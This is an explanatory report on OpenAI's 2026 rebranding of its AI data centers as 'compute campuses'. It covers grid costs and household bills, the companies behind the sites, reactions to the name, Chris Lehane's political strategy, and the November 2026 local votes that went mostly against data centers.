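# OpenAI's proposal to call its AI data centers "compute campuses"

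## What an AI data center is and how it affects its neighbors

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, plans some of the largest data centers in the United States, and in the first week of November 2026 it began calling them "compute campuses". The term appears in OpenAI's *Introducing the Grid Protectors Program*, a November 2 promise to use less electricity when the power grid is under strain. On November 5, OpenAI's *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure* added a National Community Compact and a blueprint for new laws. OpenAI uses "community compact" to mean a published set of promises to a host community, and the national compact is the common version. On November 3, between the two announcements, US voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it will protect local resources* that OpenAI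 says it was already working on its pledges by then.

How much the name and the promises matter to a host community depends on what a data center is, who owns it, and how its electricity use affects other people's bills.

### What stands on the site, and why it needs so much power

A data center is a building or group of buildings full of computer servers, with the power and cooling equipment they need. At an AI data center, most of the servers carry specialized chips. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, runs Nvidia's GB200 systems, according to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Substations, backup generators or batteries, and a great deal of cooling machinery surround the server halls. The substations lower the voltage of incoming power to a level the equipment can use, and the cooling is needed because chips turn nearly all the electricity they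 use into heat. Some sites also have their own power plant. The sites can be large. OpenAI's planned site in Effingham County, Georgia, covers 1,400 acres, a little over two square miles, according to Lannigan's *OpenAI Plans $20B Data Center in Effingham County* (2026).

Companies usually give the size of such a site in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), which measure power, the rate at which the site uses electricity. One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, or roughly the use of 700,000 homes, according to *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts* (Geman, 2026). Households are billed for energy, which is power multiplied by time and is measured in kilowatt-hours (kWh). At full power, a 1 GW data center uses a million kWh in an hour and almost 9 billion in a year.

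OpenAI is contracting for 3.2 GW in Effingham County, about the output of three reactors at Georgia's Vogtle nuclear plant, according to *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* (Kann and Swartz, 2026). Published figures for different sites do not always measure the same thing. OpenAI's figure for its site in Pike County, Ohio, is 8 "gigawatts-IT", which counts the power that the computing equipment draws but not cooling or electrical losses.

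Training a new AI model keeps many thousands of chips busy for a long time, and every answer the model then gives takes more computing. OpenAI describes a loop in which more computing produces better models, better models attract more use, and the revenue pays for more computing. In January 2025 it set a goal of securing 10 GW of capacity in the United States by 2029. By April 2026 it had passed that figure, adding more than 3 GW in 90 days. Much of this capacity is under contract but not yet running, and the loop works only as long as revenue keeps up. That is a risk for OpenAI and for anyone who shares a grid with it, because utilities build power plants and lines to last for decades.

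### Three ways to get a data center

OpenAI can rent computing from a cloud company, which runs servers and sells their use. At Abilene, it uses Oracle's cloud. Another company may own the buildings. A joint venture of the developer Crusoe and two investment firms raised $11.6 billion for the second phase of one 1.2 GW campus, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture*. (Stargate is OpenAI's program for building computing capacity.) The chain of companies can be hard for a resident to follow. In Saline Township, Michigan, Related Digital is developing a site for Oracle and OpenAI, according to Sataua's *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them 'compute campuses'* (2026). Oracle and Related Digital worked out the site's power supply with the local utility, according to OpenAI's *Stargate Community* (2026).

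OpenAI can also lease a whole site from a developer. OpenAI (2026) announced such a deal for Pike County in August. SB Energy will build, own and run the data center, and OpenAI will lease it for 20 years, paying only as finished capacity becomes available. *OpenAI is reportedly negotiating to lease a data center in Ohio* (2026) cites a June report by The Information that OpenAI would control the equipment inside. SB Energy has committed to pay for the new power lines and grid upgrades.

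In the newest arrangement, OpenAI develops a site itself, as it is doing in Effingham County. OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) lists the financing and the operating model among the details still unsettled when the company made the project public.

Who develops, owns and operates a data center matters to its host community because the November promises depend on it. The Grid Protectors Program applies to sites that OpenAI "directly develops", in Geman's words. The November 5 pledge to cover all electricity and infrastructure costs applies to future sites that OpenAI "owns and operates", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026). A town whose data center belongs to a developer or a cloud company has to rely on that company's contracts or a separate local promise.

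### How a data center can lower or raise household bills

Ratepayers, the households and businesses that buy power from a utility, pay for both fuel and equipment. Fuel costs rise with every kilowatt-hour. The cost of power plants, lines and transformers is mostly fixed, so the utility has to recover it however much electricity people use. The number of plants and lines a grid needs depends on peak demand, the highest power use, which usually comes during a heat wave or a cold snap.

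Suppose a utility has fixed grid costs of $1 billion a year and sells 20 billion kWh, so the fixed cost is 5 cents per kWh. A new data center then buys 5 billion kWh a year, about what a 570 MW load uses running constantly. If the existing plants and lines can serve it, the same $1 billion is spread over 25 billion kWh, and the fixed cost falls to 4 cents per kWh. If the data center instead requires new plants and lines costing $500 million a year, and the utility shares that cost among all its customers, $1.5 billion is spread over 25 billion kWh, and the fixed cost rises to 6 cents per kWh for everyone.

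| Invented example | Fixed costs per year | Electricity sold | Fixed cost per kWh | Share of a 1,000 kWh monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $1 billion | 20 billion kWh | 5 cents | $50 |
| Data center, no new plant | $1 billion | 25 billion kWh | 4 cents | $40 |
| Data center, new plant shared by everyone | $1.5 billion | 25 billion kWh | 6 cents | $60 |
| New plant built, but the data center never opens | $1.5 billion | 20 billion kWh | 7.5 cents | $75 |

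With these numbers households come out ahead as long as the new plant costs less than $250 million a year.

A utility can also keep the $500 million off other customers' bills by signing a large-load agreement, a contract that sets prices, guarantees and conditions of service for a very large power user, and charging the new plant to the data center alone. If the data center also pays its share of the old costs, everyone else's price returns to 4 cents. Alternatively, the data center can be a flexible load, meaning it can reduce or shift its power use at short notice. It can agree to cut its use when the utility asks, an arrangement called demand response. If it reliably cuts back at the peak, the grid needs less new plant. OpenAI has made this argument in a filing to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power markets and interstate transmission.

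Up to 2024, the United States as a whole seems to have been nearer the 4-cent case. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates that data centers modestly lowered household electricity rates between 2015 and 2024. Comparing states directly could mislead, since developers may choose places where they expect power to stay cheap. Watten and colleagues therefore used the length of interstate highway that a 1947 federal plan gave each state to predict each state's data center capacity. Fiber-optic cables tend to follow those highways, and data centers follow the cables. After adjusting for population and economic output, the plan should not affect today's electricity prices in any other way. By this method, doubling data center capacity cut household rates by 3.5%, with an uncertainty range of 1.4% to 12.1%. For 2019 to 2024 alone, the effect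 was about half as large, and simpler comparisons within states put it close to zero. It is fairly safe to conclude that data centers did not raise average household rates in those years, but how much they lowered them is much less certain.

This may not hold for sites of several gigawatts. *AI for AI* (2026) notes that the evidence comes from a period of modest growth and underused plants, and that building new plants at the pace now required could raise prices instead. Watten and colleagues also warn that gas turbines are on back order, transformers are scarce, and if the expected demand never arrives, the cost of plants built for it will be spread over fewer kilowatt-hours. The 7.5-cent row of the table shows this last case, and the risk of it is why states such as Kansas and Michigan have sought minimum bills or long contracts from large users. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and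 The Brattle Group's *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026) points to PJM, the grid region that runs from New Jersey to Illinois, as a place where the earlier pattern may already be ending.

The invented example also leaves out wholesale prices. In many states, utilities and retailers buy electricity on a wholesale market. When a large new user adds demand, more expensive plants have to run, which raises the price for every buyer. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models what would happen if all 371 data center projects announced in Texas, 38.9 GW in total, were running by 2030. In its main case, household costs in the summer season would rise by 1.64 cents per kWh, or $16.40 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kWh. Wholesale prices account for 68% of that increase, and transmission charges for the other 32%.

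So a company can pay for every line and substation it needs and still raise its neighbors' electricity prices. This should matter less in Georgia, where a regulated utility owns most of its plants and a state commission approves its prices, than in Ohio, which is part of the PJM market. Zhou and colleagues also found that the increase shrinks to 0.92 cents if developers can build gas plants beside the data centers. That helps households across Texas, but it means people living next to a data center also live near a gas plant.

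A data center does not necessarily explain a particular rise in an electricity bill. Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and colleagues (2026) report in *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* that the average household price rose by more than twice the rate of inflation in 2025. They trace the increases to a mix of causes that differs by region, including storm damage, grid repairs, fuel prices and growing demand. Utility Dive (2026), using Berkeley Lab's figures, reported that household rates have gone up 33% since 2019 before adjusting for inflation, so people were already paying more when the data centers came up for a vote.

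### What else neighbors notice

Roughly 70% of Americans oppose a data center near them, according to a Gallup poll that Watten and colleagues cite, and bills are only part of the reason. Water is another common worry. Many new sites use closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same water and needs little more after the first fill. OpenAI says the first fill at Abilene takes about two Olympic swimming pools of water per building, and that the whole cooling system should then use about as much water in a year as four households. The annual figure excludes the water that power plants use to generate the electricity.

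Cooling fans and backup generators make noise, and the generators pollute the air when they run. Construction brings years of truck traffic and most of the jobs. In Pike County, OpenAI expects 35,000 construction jobs over six years and 2,500 permanent ones. Effingham County's $20 billion project would create up to 1,000 permanent jobs, or one for every $20 million. The county would mainly gain tax revenue, and its leaders say the project could let them end county property taxes on people's own homes. These are forecasts by a company and officials who want the project.

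### Who decides

No single body approves a data center. A county or township board decides on zoning and site plans, and it can pass a moratorium, a temporary legal halt to approving or building data centers. Residents may hear of a project late because local officials sometimes sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that binds them to keep the project's details secret, and because land already zoned for industry may need no rezoning vote. The Effingham County site already had industrial zoning. When OpenAI held an open house there in July, residents said they felt blindsided and asked why there had been no public meetings or votes, according to Coastal Courier's *Open AI comes to Effingham* (2026).

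County boards face residents who are angry about their electricity bills, but they have little say over those bills. A state's public service commission regulates utilities and approves their prices and some of their contracts. In Georgia, the commission's staff approved the power contract for OpenAI's site and added new protections for ratepayers, Kann and Swartz reported. At the federal level, FERC has told grid operators to justify or reform how they connect large power users, and a Senate bill would explicitly let states require data centers to limit their power use at times, according to Geman.

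### Timeline, January to November 2026

- January 20: OpenAI promised that its Stargate sites would pay their own way on energy, following a similar pledge by Microsoft, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs* (2026).
- March: The White House issued a Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which seven large technology companies signed.
- April 29: OpenAI announced that it had passed its goal of securing 10 GW.
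- July 22: OpenAI announced its own site in Effingham County, Georgia.
- August 17: OpenAI announced its lease in Pike County, Ohio.
- Late August: Georgia's utility regulator approved the Effingham County power contract, as Pattanaik (2026), in *Georgia Power's supply contract with OpenAI gets regulatory nod*, reported on August 27.
- November 1: Axios reported on OpenAI's plans for a publicity campaign and a new name, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Might Rebrand Its Data Centers As 'AI Compute Campuses'* (2026).
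- November 2: OpenAI launched the Grid Protectors Program.
- November 3: Voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject.
- November 5: OpenAI published the National Community Compact and its blueprint for new laws.
- November 17: Effingham County's commissioners approved OpenAI's site plan and put off a vote on a moratorium until January, according to Effingham Herald's *Effingham Approves OpenAI Site Plan, Tables Moratorium* (2026).

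## The new name and the reactions to it

Axios made the new name public a day before OpenAI used it in an announcement. On Sunday, November 1, two days before the midterm elections, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, reported that OpenAI would begin a policy and publicity campaign right after the vote. Part of the plan was to persuade people to call its data centers "AI compute campuses". VandeHei and Allen had spoken to Chris Lehane, who leads OpenAI's political work as its chief global affairs officer, and their column mostly describes the plan in OpenAI's own terms. Axios has a content licensing and technology agreement with OpenAI, as Allen (2026) told newsletter readers in *Post-election AI blitz*.

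An OpenAI spokesperson then defended the name in a statement to Business Insider, quoted on November 2 in TechSpot's *OpenAI's plan to make data centers less hated* (2026). The spokesperson, who no longer put "AI" at the front of the name, said "compute campuses" better described "the scale and role of the infrastructure we're building for AI". The spokesperson called the sites long-term investments in computing, energy infrastructure and skilled work, and said OpenAI wanted host communities to help shape them and share in the opportunities.

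OpenAI used the term before the election, on November 2, when it launched the Grid Protectors Program. On November 5 it put the term in the title of its proposals for new laws, the "Compute Campus Policy Blueprint".

### OpenAI's argument for the name

OpenAI argues that its sites differ from what Axios called "legacy data centers" in both their size and their effect on the local economy. According to Sataua's summary of the blueprint, specialized equipment and recurring hardware upgrades can create lasting demand for skilled workers and local suppliers.

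A compute campus could keep providing work after it is built, unlike a warehouse, which needs few people once construction ends. AI chips go out of date within years, while the buildings last for decades. Each time OpenAI replaces the chips, workers have to take out the old servers, install new ones, and often rework the power and cooling. If it replaced them every five years, a 20-year lease like the one in Pike County, Ohio, would include three rounds of replacement. A site with many buildings could stagger this work so that crews were always refitting one building or another, giving a local electrical contractor enough steady work to plan a business around.

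OpenAI is right about the size of its sites. *Power Access for AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes a power-saving demonstration at a 70 MW data center testbed. OpenAI's 3.2 GW site in Effingham County would draw about 46 times as much power. The term "data center" now covers both, and a separate term for the largest sites could be useful. It might even help opponents, since a resident who hears "data center" may picture something the size of a supermarket.

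The claim about jobs is harder to accept as a reason for a new name. Operators of ordinary data centers also replace their servers every few years, so upgrades alone don't set OpenAI's sites apart. The forecast permanent staffs also don't seem unusually large for the sites' size. Effingham County expects up to 1,000 permanent jobs at 3.2 GW, and OpenAI expects 2,500 in Pike County at 8 GW of computing equipment. Both work out to one job for every 3.2 MW. At that rate, a 70 MW data center would employ about 22 people, and many ordinary ones may employ as many.

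These forecasts may leave out contractors who come in for the upgrades, and OpenAI's extra jobs would have to be among them. It is unclear how many of those jobs would go to local people. Much of the cost of an upgrade is the chips, which come from factories far from Georgia or Ohio, and a specialist crew can travel from site to site. The work most likely to go to local people is installation, wiring and plumbing. OpenAI has promised a yearly report on local hiring in Pike County, which could eventually show whether its argument holds there.

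### What people called these sites before

"Campus" was already an ordinary word in the data center business for a site with several buildings. CSIS wrote about "data center campuses" without explaining the phrase and used "AI compute centers" in the same discussion, so both halves of OpenAI's term were in use. In August, Deutscher (2026) called the Pike County site an "AI data center campus" in the headline *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. The full headline of *OpenAI*, in the trade publication Data Centre Magazine, calls the Effingham County project a "3.2GW AI Campus".

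OpenAI itself had no fixed term for most of 2026.

| Date | OpenAI's wording | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| January | "Stargate AI campuses", "AI campus" | OpenAI's community plan for its Stargate sites |
| April | "data center locations" | OpenAI's account of its search for more sites |
| July | "AI infrastructure" | Title of the Effingham County announcement |
| August | "the full data center" | Announcement of the Pike County lease |
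| November 2 | "compute campuses" | Launch of the Grid Protectors Program |
| November 5 | "Compute Campus" | Title of the blueprint for new laws |

Before the name change, OpenAI used the term "AI data centers" in its filing to FERC, as one would expect in a document for regulators.

OpenAI was already using "campus" in January, in wording close to the new name, for sites that Oracle and Microsoft were helping to develop. In November it settled on one term and began arguing openly that the term should replace "data center", the phrase that opponents put on their signs and that voters were about to see on ballots. "Compute", used as a noun, is industry shorthand for computing power. Few people outside the industry use it that way, so most residents will understand the name mainly from the word "campus".

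### Lehane's wider campaign

According to Lapowsky's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, Lehane worked in the Clinton White House before joining OpenAI, helped the home-rental company Airbnb resist local housing regulation, and then set up Fairshake, a political fund that spent heavily against critics of cryptocurrency in the 2024 elections. He has called himself a "master of disaster".

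The work that led to the new name went on for most of 2026. In January, Jones (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out policy roadmap for US midterm elections* on proposals Lehane had written for candidates of both parties, including free access to basic AI tools and a national tracker of the productivity gains from technology. Later, with Congress deadlocked on AI, Lehane turned to the states, a strategy he calls "reverse federalism", according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*. From August, his team collected policy proposals for use after the midterms, some new and some "repackaged", as VandeHei and Allen put it.

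The resulting plan covered data centers, mandatory safeguards for the most powerful AI systems (which Lehane calls "speed limits"), help for workers and small businesses, and international standards. OpenAI aimed it partly at people who might run for president in 2028. For data centers, the plan combined the new name with promises to the communities that host them and proposals for state laws.

On November 2, Politico published a memo by Lehane titled "2028: The AI Election". *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the memo sets out five questions for presidential candidates, on safety and human control, taxes, children and jobs, affordability, and competition with China. Lehane compares 2028 to 1932, when Franklin D. Roosevelt won the presidency and went on to offer the New Deal. He wants a candidate to find a "third path" between letting AI advance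 without limits and leaving control of it to a small elite.

In the memo, Lehane also warns Democratic candidates that supporting a moratorium on data centers may be popular now but could embarrass them later. He imagines an early Democratic event in 2028 at which a moderator asks the candidates to raise their hands if they support a moratorium. In his scenario, the United States could lose its lead in AI to China six months later because it lacks computing power. Lehane suggests that backing a moratorium could turn out to be "the 2028 version" of the 2002 vote on the Iraq war. Many Democrats in Congress voted to authorize that war when it had wide public support, and the vote later hurt some of them when they ran for president.

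This makes some sense as a warning about political risk, because a candidate could suffer for a shortage of computing power just by being on record in favor of one of its possible causes. It is much weaker as an argument about computing power. Large data centers take years to build, so a show of hands in early 2028 could not itself produce a shortage by that summer. A presidential candidate's moratorium would presumably also be national, whereas most decisions residents face concern one county or township, and a developer who loses there can try another. The comparison with 2002 is also inexact, because Congress was then voting on an actual war.

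The memo also shows why OpenAI was worried. By Lehane's count, one in five ads by Democratic candidates or groups mentioned data centers by early October. Most of the ads critical of data centers that month ran in a few states where companies are planning and building sites, mainly Michigan, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Texas. OpenAI has projects in three of those four states.

Lehane counters with his own polling, in which 66% of voters support continuing to develop AI, including 53% who also want stronger safeguards, and 24% prefer a pause. The polling comes from a company with a stake in the results, and even if accurate, it is weak evidence of what voters think about data centers. Someone can want better AI and still not want a data center nearby, and the Gallup finding that roughly 70% of Americans oppose one near them suggests that many people hold both views.

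Lehane also writes that OpenAI's analysts found likely Chinese influence operations posting comments and images in the United States that blamed AI construction for higher household electricity bills. Even if foreign accounts are spreading this worry, it can be reasonable in a place like Ohio, because whether a data center raises bills depends on the local grid and the contract. Writing about similar accusations, TechSpot said more bluntly that the Chinese campaigns use true facts.

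### The critics, and OpenAI's reply

Allen Adamson, a veteran brand strategist, gave Sataua the most developed criticism of the name. He thinks a new name works best after the product has improved, because people then have a reason to look again. He compared OpenAI's move to Facebook renaming itself Meta, which he thought it did partly to get away from public anger at social media. Facebook was still a social media company afterward, and he thinks OpenAI's new name won't change what a data center is either.

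His second objection is to the word "campus." He said that "a campus implies a university, not a warehouse," and that a name should not lead people to expect more than they will find. The Effingham County site will mostly hold servers and power equipment. The word might fit if OpenAI were putting its researchers there.

The Meta comparison is imperfect because billions of people already used Facebook every day when the company changed its name, and they could see that nothing had changed. Most people who hear about a planned data center have never been inside one, so a name can do more to shape their first impression. Adamson's rule about timing is a more serious problem for OpenAI. The company could answer that the new promises it published in the same week as the name are the improvement, but the promise on costs covers only future sites, so residents had no finished example to visit when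 the name appeared.

Brendan Steinhauser is a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns for safeguards on the technology. He told Sataua that the new term might confuse residents at first but would not change how they felt once they understood what was coming. They would still see "a big ugly thing in my neighborhood" that used water and raised their energy costs. He could be right about how residents will react even where their complaints are doubtful. For example, a site with closed-loop cooling may use little water, but residents would not learn that from the word "campus".

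Neither man reported testing the name on residents, so experiments on renaming other disputed facilities are better evidence of whether a name can change minds. TechSpot was also skeptical, citing a survey from earlier in 2026 in which more Americans said they would rather live next to a nuclear power plant than a data center. The survey reflects how unpopular data centers have become, but it can't separate dislike of the name from dislike of the buildings.

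Environmental groups see the change as an empty public relations stunt, according to a summary of an Android Headlines article that McGovern (2026) posted on the social network Mastodon. The summary does not include the groups' names or reasons, so it is weak evidence of what environmental organizations in general think.

OpenAI told Sataua that it wants the sites to bring "lasting local jobs" and help the wider local economy, and that residents should have a voice in their construction. The statement to Business Insider had presented "compute campuses" as the better description of what OpenAI is building. OpenAI's position to Sataua is more modest, because it treats the jobs and wider development as a goal. Until the jobs arrive, the name is open to Adamson's complaint about overpromising, because it describes something OpenAI has yet to achieve.

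Lehane's own account of the opposition also gives reason to doubt that a new name would help much. On November 5 he wrote on LinkedIn that data centers had become a proxy for worries about affordability, corporate power and communities losing control over their future. If he is right, people are not mainly objecting to the term "data center", and a name that a company picks and then asks a town to use could even add to the worry about control. However, VandeHei and Allen called the rebranding "intentionally provocative", and it may have succeeded as a provocation. Within days, several outlets that might have ignored another list of corporate pledges had run stories about the name.

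### Who uses the term

Journalists mostly reported the name without adopting it. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'*, put it in quotation marks on November 2. Combs (2026), in *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake*, did the same four days later and used "data centre" for the facilities themselves. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*, covered the November 5 promises without using OpenAI's term. EconoTimes came closest to adopting the name, with "computing campuses" in a headline without quotation marks, though OpenAI's phrase is "compute campuses".

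Lehane did not use the new name consistently either. In the same LinkedIn post, on the day OpenAI published its Compute Campus Policy Blueprint, he wrote, "Voters made their concerns about data centers clear." Google announced a $17 billion project in Wyoming that day and promised to pay the full cost of its electricity. The web address of Google's announcement still contains "data center".

It is uncertain how far the term had spread by early December 2026. Almost all the known examples come from the first week of November, and none shows another AI company, a utility or a public official using "compute campus" as an ordinary term. Another new name from that autumn spread faster because President Trump backed it. TechSpot reports that he signed an order in September renaming artificial intelligence "superintelligence"; the Justice Department soon used the new word in a statement about a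 fraud case, and Elon Musk renamed SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI.

OpenAI is asking state lawmakers to adopt rules from a document with "Compute Campus" in the title. If a legislature copied the phrase into a statute, utilities and county boards in that state would have to use it, even if residents never did. The legal definition would then matter more than the name, since a county can restrict buildings full of servers whatever their owner calls them.

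## The votes on data centers of November 3, 2026

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers. The side that wanted limits won 40 of them, and voters approved 17 full or partial bans. These counts come from *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), which sorted the measures for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of US elections.

| What voters decided on | Measures | Where | Result |
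|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Passed |
| Partial ban, often on large sites only | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Passed |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Adams County, Ohio | Passed |
| Public vote before a large project | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin | Passed |
| Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Perry, Ohio | Passed |
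| Advisory question against data centers | 2 | Illinois | Passed |
| Advisory question in favor of them | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Defeated |
| Permission to build on certain land | 5 | Wilmington, Ohio (4); Boulder City, Nevada | Defeated |
| Terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Ashville, Ohio | Defeated |
| Extra review of large projects | 1 | Harwood, North Dakota | Defeated |

Nine of the 41 measures were advisory and changed no law. *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) reports that nearly 80% of voters in Joliet, Illinois, said the city council should not approve AI data centers, and that between 74% and 83% of voters in four Illinois townships voted no. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Georgia and Michigan had none, so nobody voted on OpenAI's sites in Effingham County or Saline Township.

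A required public vote lets residents veto a project. Janesville now needs voters' approval before it can sell, lease or approve development of a former General Motors site for any project costing more than $450 million. Ballotpedia News (2026) reported that a developer had proposed an $8 billion, 800 MW data center there. If voters turn down one plan, the next plan needs its own referendum. The rule would also apply to a $500 million car factory, which is a fair argument against it.

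Port Washington, another Wisconsin city, had passed a similar rule in April by 2,710 votes to 1,371. *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) described the vote as the first of its kind. Residents must now approve any large "tax incremental district", an area where the city spends the extra property tax from new development on that development's costs. The rule applies only to future districts, not to the city's existing data center project, which President Trump had backed.

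### Why the counts differ

CNBC also counted 41 measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC described all of them as restrictions, although 13 would have allowed or endorsed data centers. Capital B, a news site that covers Black communities, put the total at "nearly 40" in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026), which also reported that 77% of voters opposed data centers and that more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives. Mahoney's claim that voters everywhere except Harwood banned data centers or halted every planned one is too strong, given the advisory questions and places like Janesville.

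The polling firm Redbud Consulting counted 45, according to *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026). Counts are likely to differ because each organization decides which measures to include. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) includes a measure when "the question itself is about data centers", and a rule about any project over $450 million is a borderline case. Bloomberg's figure of 46 wins for limits happens to match Ballotpedia's total for the whole year. By November 13, voters had chosen limits in 46 of the 47 measures decided in 2026, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026).

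### Conneaut, Boulder City and Harwood

Conneaut, in northeastern Ohio, banned data centers that use more than 25 MW. Heath (2026) reported in *Did anger over data centers lead to Nevada's blue tsunami?* that about two-thirds of the city's voters backed the measure. Three other Ohio cities, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, passed bans with the same limit, according to Trapnell (2026) in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. The limit allows a small ordinary data center, but OpenAI's site in Pike County would use 320 times that much power.

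Data centers were also an issue in Ohio's Senate race. The Republican senator, Jon Husted, had supported tax breaks for data centers and called the centers a tremendous economic opportunity, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). The Democrat Sherrod Brown called Husted "the face of data centers" and won. Across the country, supporters of limits cited concerns about water, electricity, land and noise. Conneaut's voters split between the two candidates for governor, so the ban must have had supporters in both parties.

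In Boulder City, Nevada, Question 1 asked whether to allow data centers on roughly 14,000 acres of city-owned desert, where the city already leases land for solar power, batteries and a gas plant. Supporters said the city would need new revenue as its solar leases ran out. Opponents worried about water and power. Nearly 71% voted no, in a city where registered Republicans outnumber Democrats by more than two to one.

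The question did not name a project, so voters rejected all data centers on that land. Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, came closer to rejecting a particular one. Residents petitioned for a vote after the city rezoned four parcels for a proposed $6 billion data center, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. In November, voters overturned the rezoning of all four.

The industry's one win was in Harwood, a town of fewer than 1,000 people near Fargo. Voters there rejected a measure on large projects by 325 to 105, according to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026). The measure would have required an independent review of a project's technical claims, more public information, at least one public hearing, and written findings based on "substantial" evidence, but it would not have banned anything.

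The measure's sponsors were residents angry about a 280 MW data center that Applied Digital is building in the town for Oracle. The mayor had signed a nondisclosure agreement with the company in July 2025. Michael Swartz, a software developer who led the campaign, told Rogelberg that residents learned of the project about three weeks before construction began. Applied Digital replied that its projects involve town halls and meetings well beyond what the law requires.

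Mayor Blake Hankey objected that the new rules would also apply to other businesses and would be "financially burdensome to a city our size". The regional chamber of commerce and a group of residents paid for mailers against the measure. Swartz also complained that the ballot summary had made the proposal sound more burdensome than it was, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026).

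The measure would not have affected the existing project. Someone who disliked the data center could have voted no to spare a tiny town the cost of consultants, so Harwood's vote is weak evidence that any community wants a data center.

### What the polls add

Most of the country had no measure to vote on, so polls are the better guide to national opinion.

| Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
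|---|---|---|
| Americans (Gallup) | A data center near them | Roughly 70% opposed |
| Ohioans (Bowling Green State University, October) | A temporary ban on new data centers | 71% in favor |
| US voters (NBC exit poll) | How much AI and data centers mattered in their vote for Congress | 56% said a major or crucial factor |
| Nevada voters (exit poll) | A new data center in their community | 69% opposed |
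| Nevada voters (same poll) | How much data centers mattered in their vote | 25% said a crucial factor |

The Ohio result is the most striking because a pause on new construction would apply well beyond anyone's own neighborhood, while people who object to a large project near their home often accept that it has to go somewhere. However, Brown's campaign had been attacking data centers for months, and other states might answer differently.

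The NBC question is harder to interpret because it combined AI with data centers. A voter who feared losing a job to AI could call the subject crucial without caring where data centers are built. Heath noted that the Associated Press found the issue motivated voters less than the cost of living did.

In one survey, more Americans said they would rather live next to a nuclear power plant than a data center. Someone can prefer the nuclear plant and still want neither, so the comparison doesn't measure how many people would actively oppose either one.

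### Why people object

People mention electricity bills most readily. Jamil Davis, who organizes for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people on their doorsteps almost always brought up utility bills and data centers. Mahoney blames data centers for helping to raise utility prices nationwide. The work of Watten and colleagues offers little support for that claim through 2024, but voters were deciding about future data centers, many of them far larger. The worry is reasonable in Ohio, which buys power on a regional wholesale market.

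How much water matters depends on the place and the cooling. Boulder City is in a desert, so residents have reason to ask about every gallon. Grove City's measure requires a public vote on projects that use more than 500,000 gallons a day, and a site with closed-loop cooling might stay well below that. (It would still need a vote if it used more than 20 MW or 50 acres.)

People who live near data centers worry about noise and air pollution. In Harwood, Swartz pointed to an elementary school within about a mile of the data center. Mahoney describes the pollution as part of a longer history of industry in Black neighborhoods. She traces much of the current opposition to Memphis, where Black-led groups fought Elon Musk's xAI over its data center.

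Secrecy can turn people against a project even if they have no strong view of data centers. In Festus, Missouri, a Republican candidate for county office criticized how officials had communicated about a $6 billion data center and won the primary against rivals who had taken no public position, according to the Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers*. A company can stop using NDAs on its next project, but that won't undo the months when residents didn't know what their mayor knew about an earlier one.

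Distrust of large companies is harder to separate from the rest. It is clearest in disputes over who gets the money, such as Perry's demand for financial guarantees from developers who want tax breaks. David Damore, a political scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, told Heath that Boulder City residents may have felt "a little bait and switch" when a solar developer proposed a data center. Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) concluded from its own November poll that larger payments would not win people over, which suggests that a better deal is not mainly what they want.

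### The claim of Chinese influence

Lehane suggested in his memo that posts from likely Chinese influence operations had contributed to some of the anger over bills. Stanciuc's account of the memo includes no evidence beyond the posts.

Such posts may well exist. To show that they affected the vote, OpenAI would need to establish how many people in places like Conneaut saw them, and that those people had not already objected. The record of local organizing makes a large effect unlikely. In Boulder City, hundreds of residents had been protesting, painting yard signs and filling public meetings since at least the spring, as Schneider (2026) reported in *Boulder City residents rally against data center proposal over environmental concerns*. Wilmington's campaigners collected 1,529 signatures by March. Household electricity rates had also risen by a third since 2019, which anyone could see on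 their bills.

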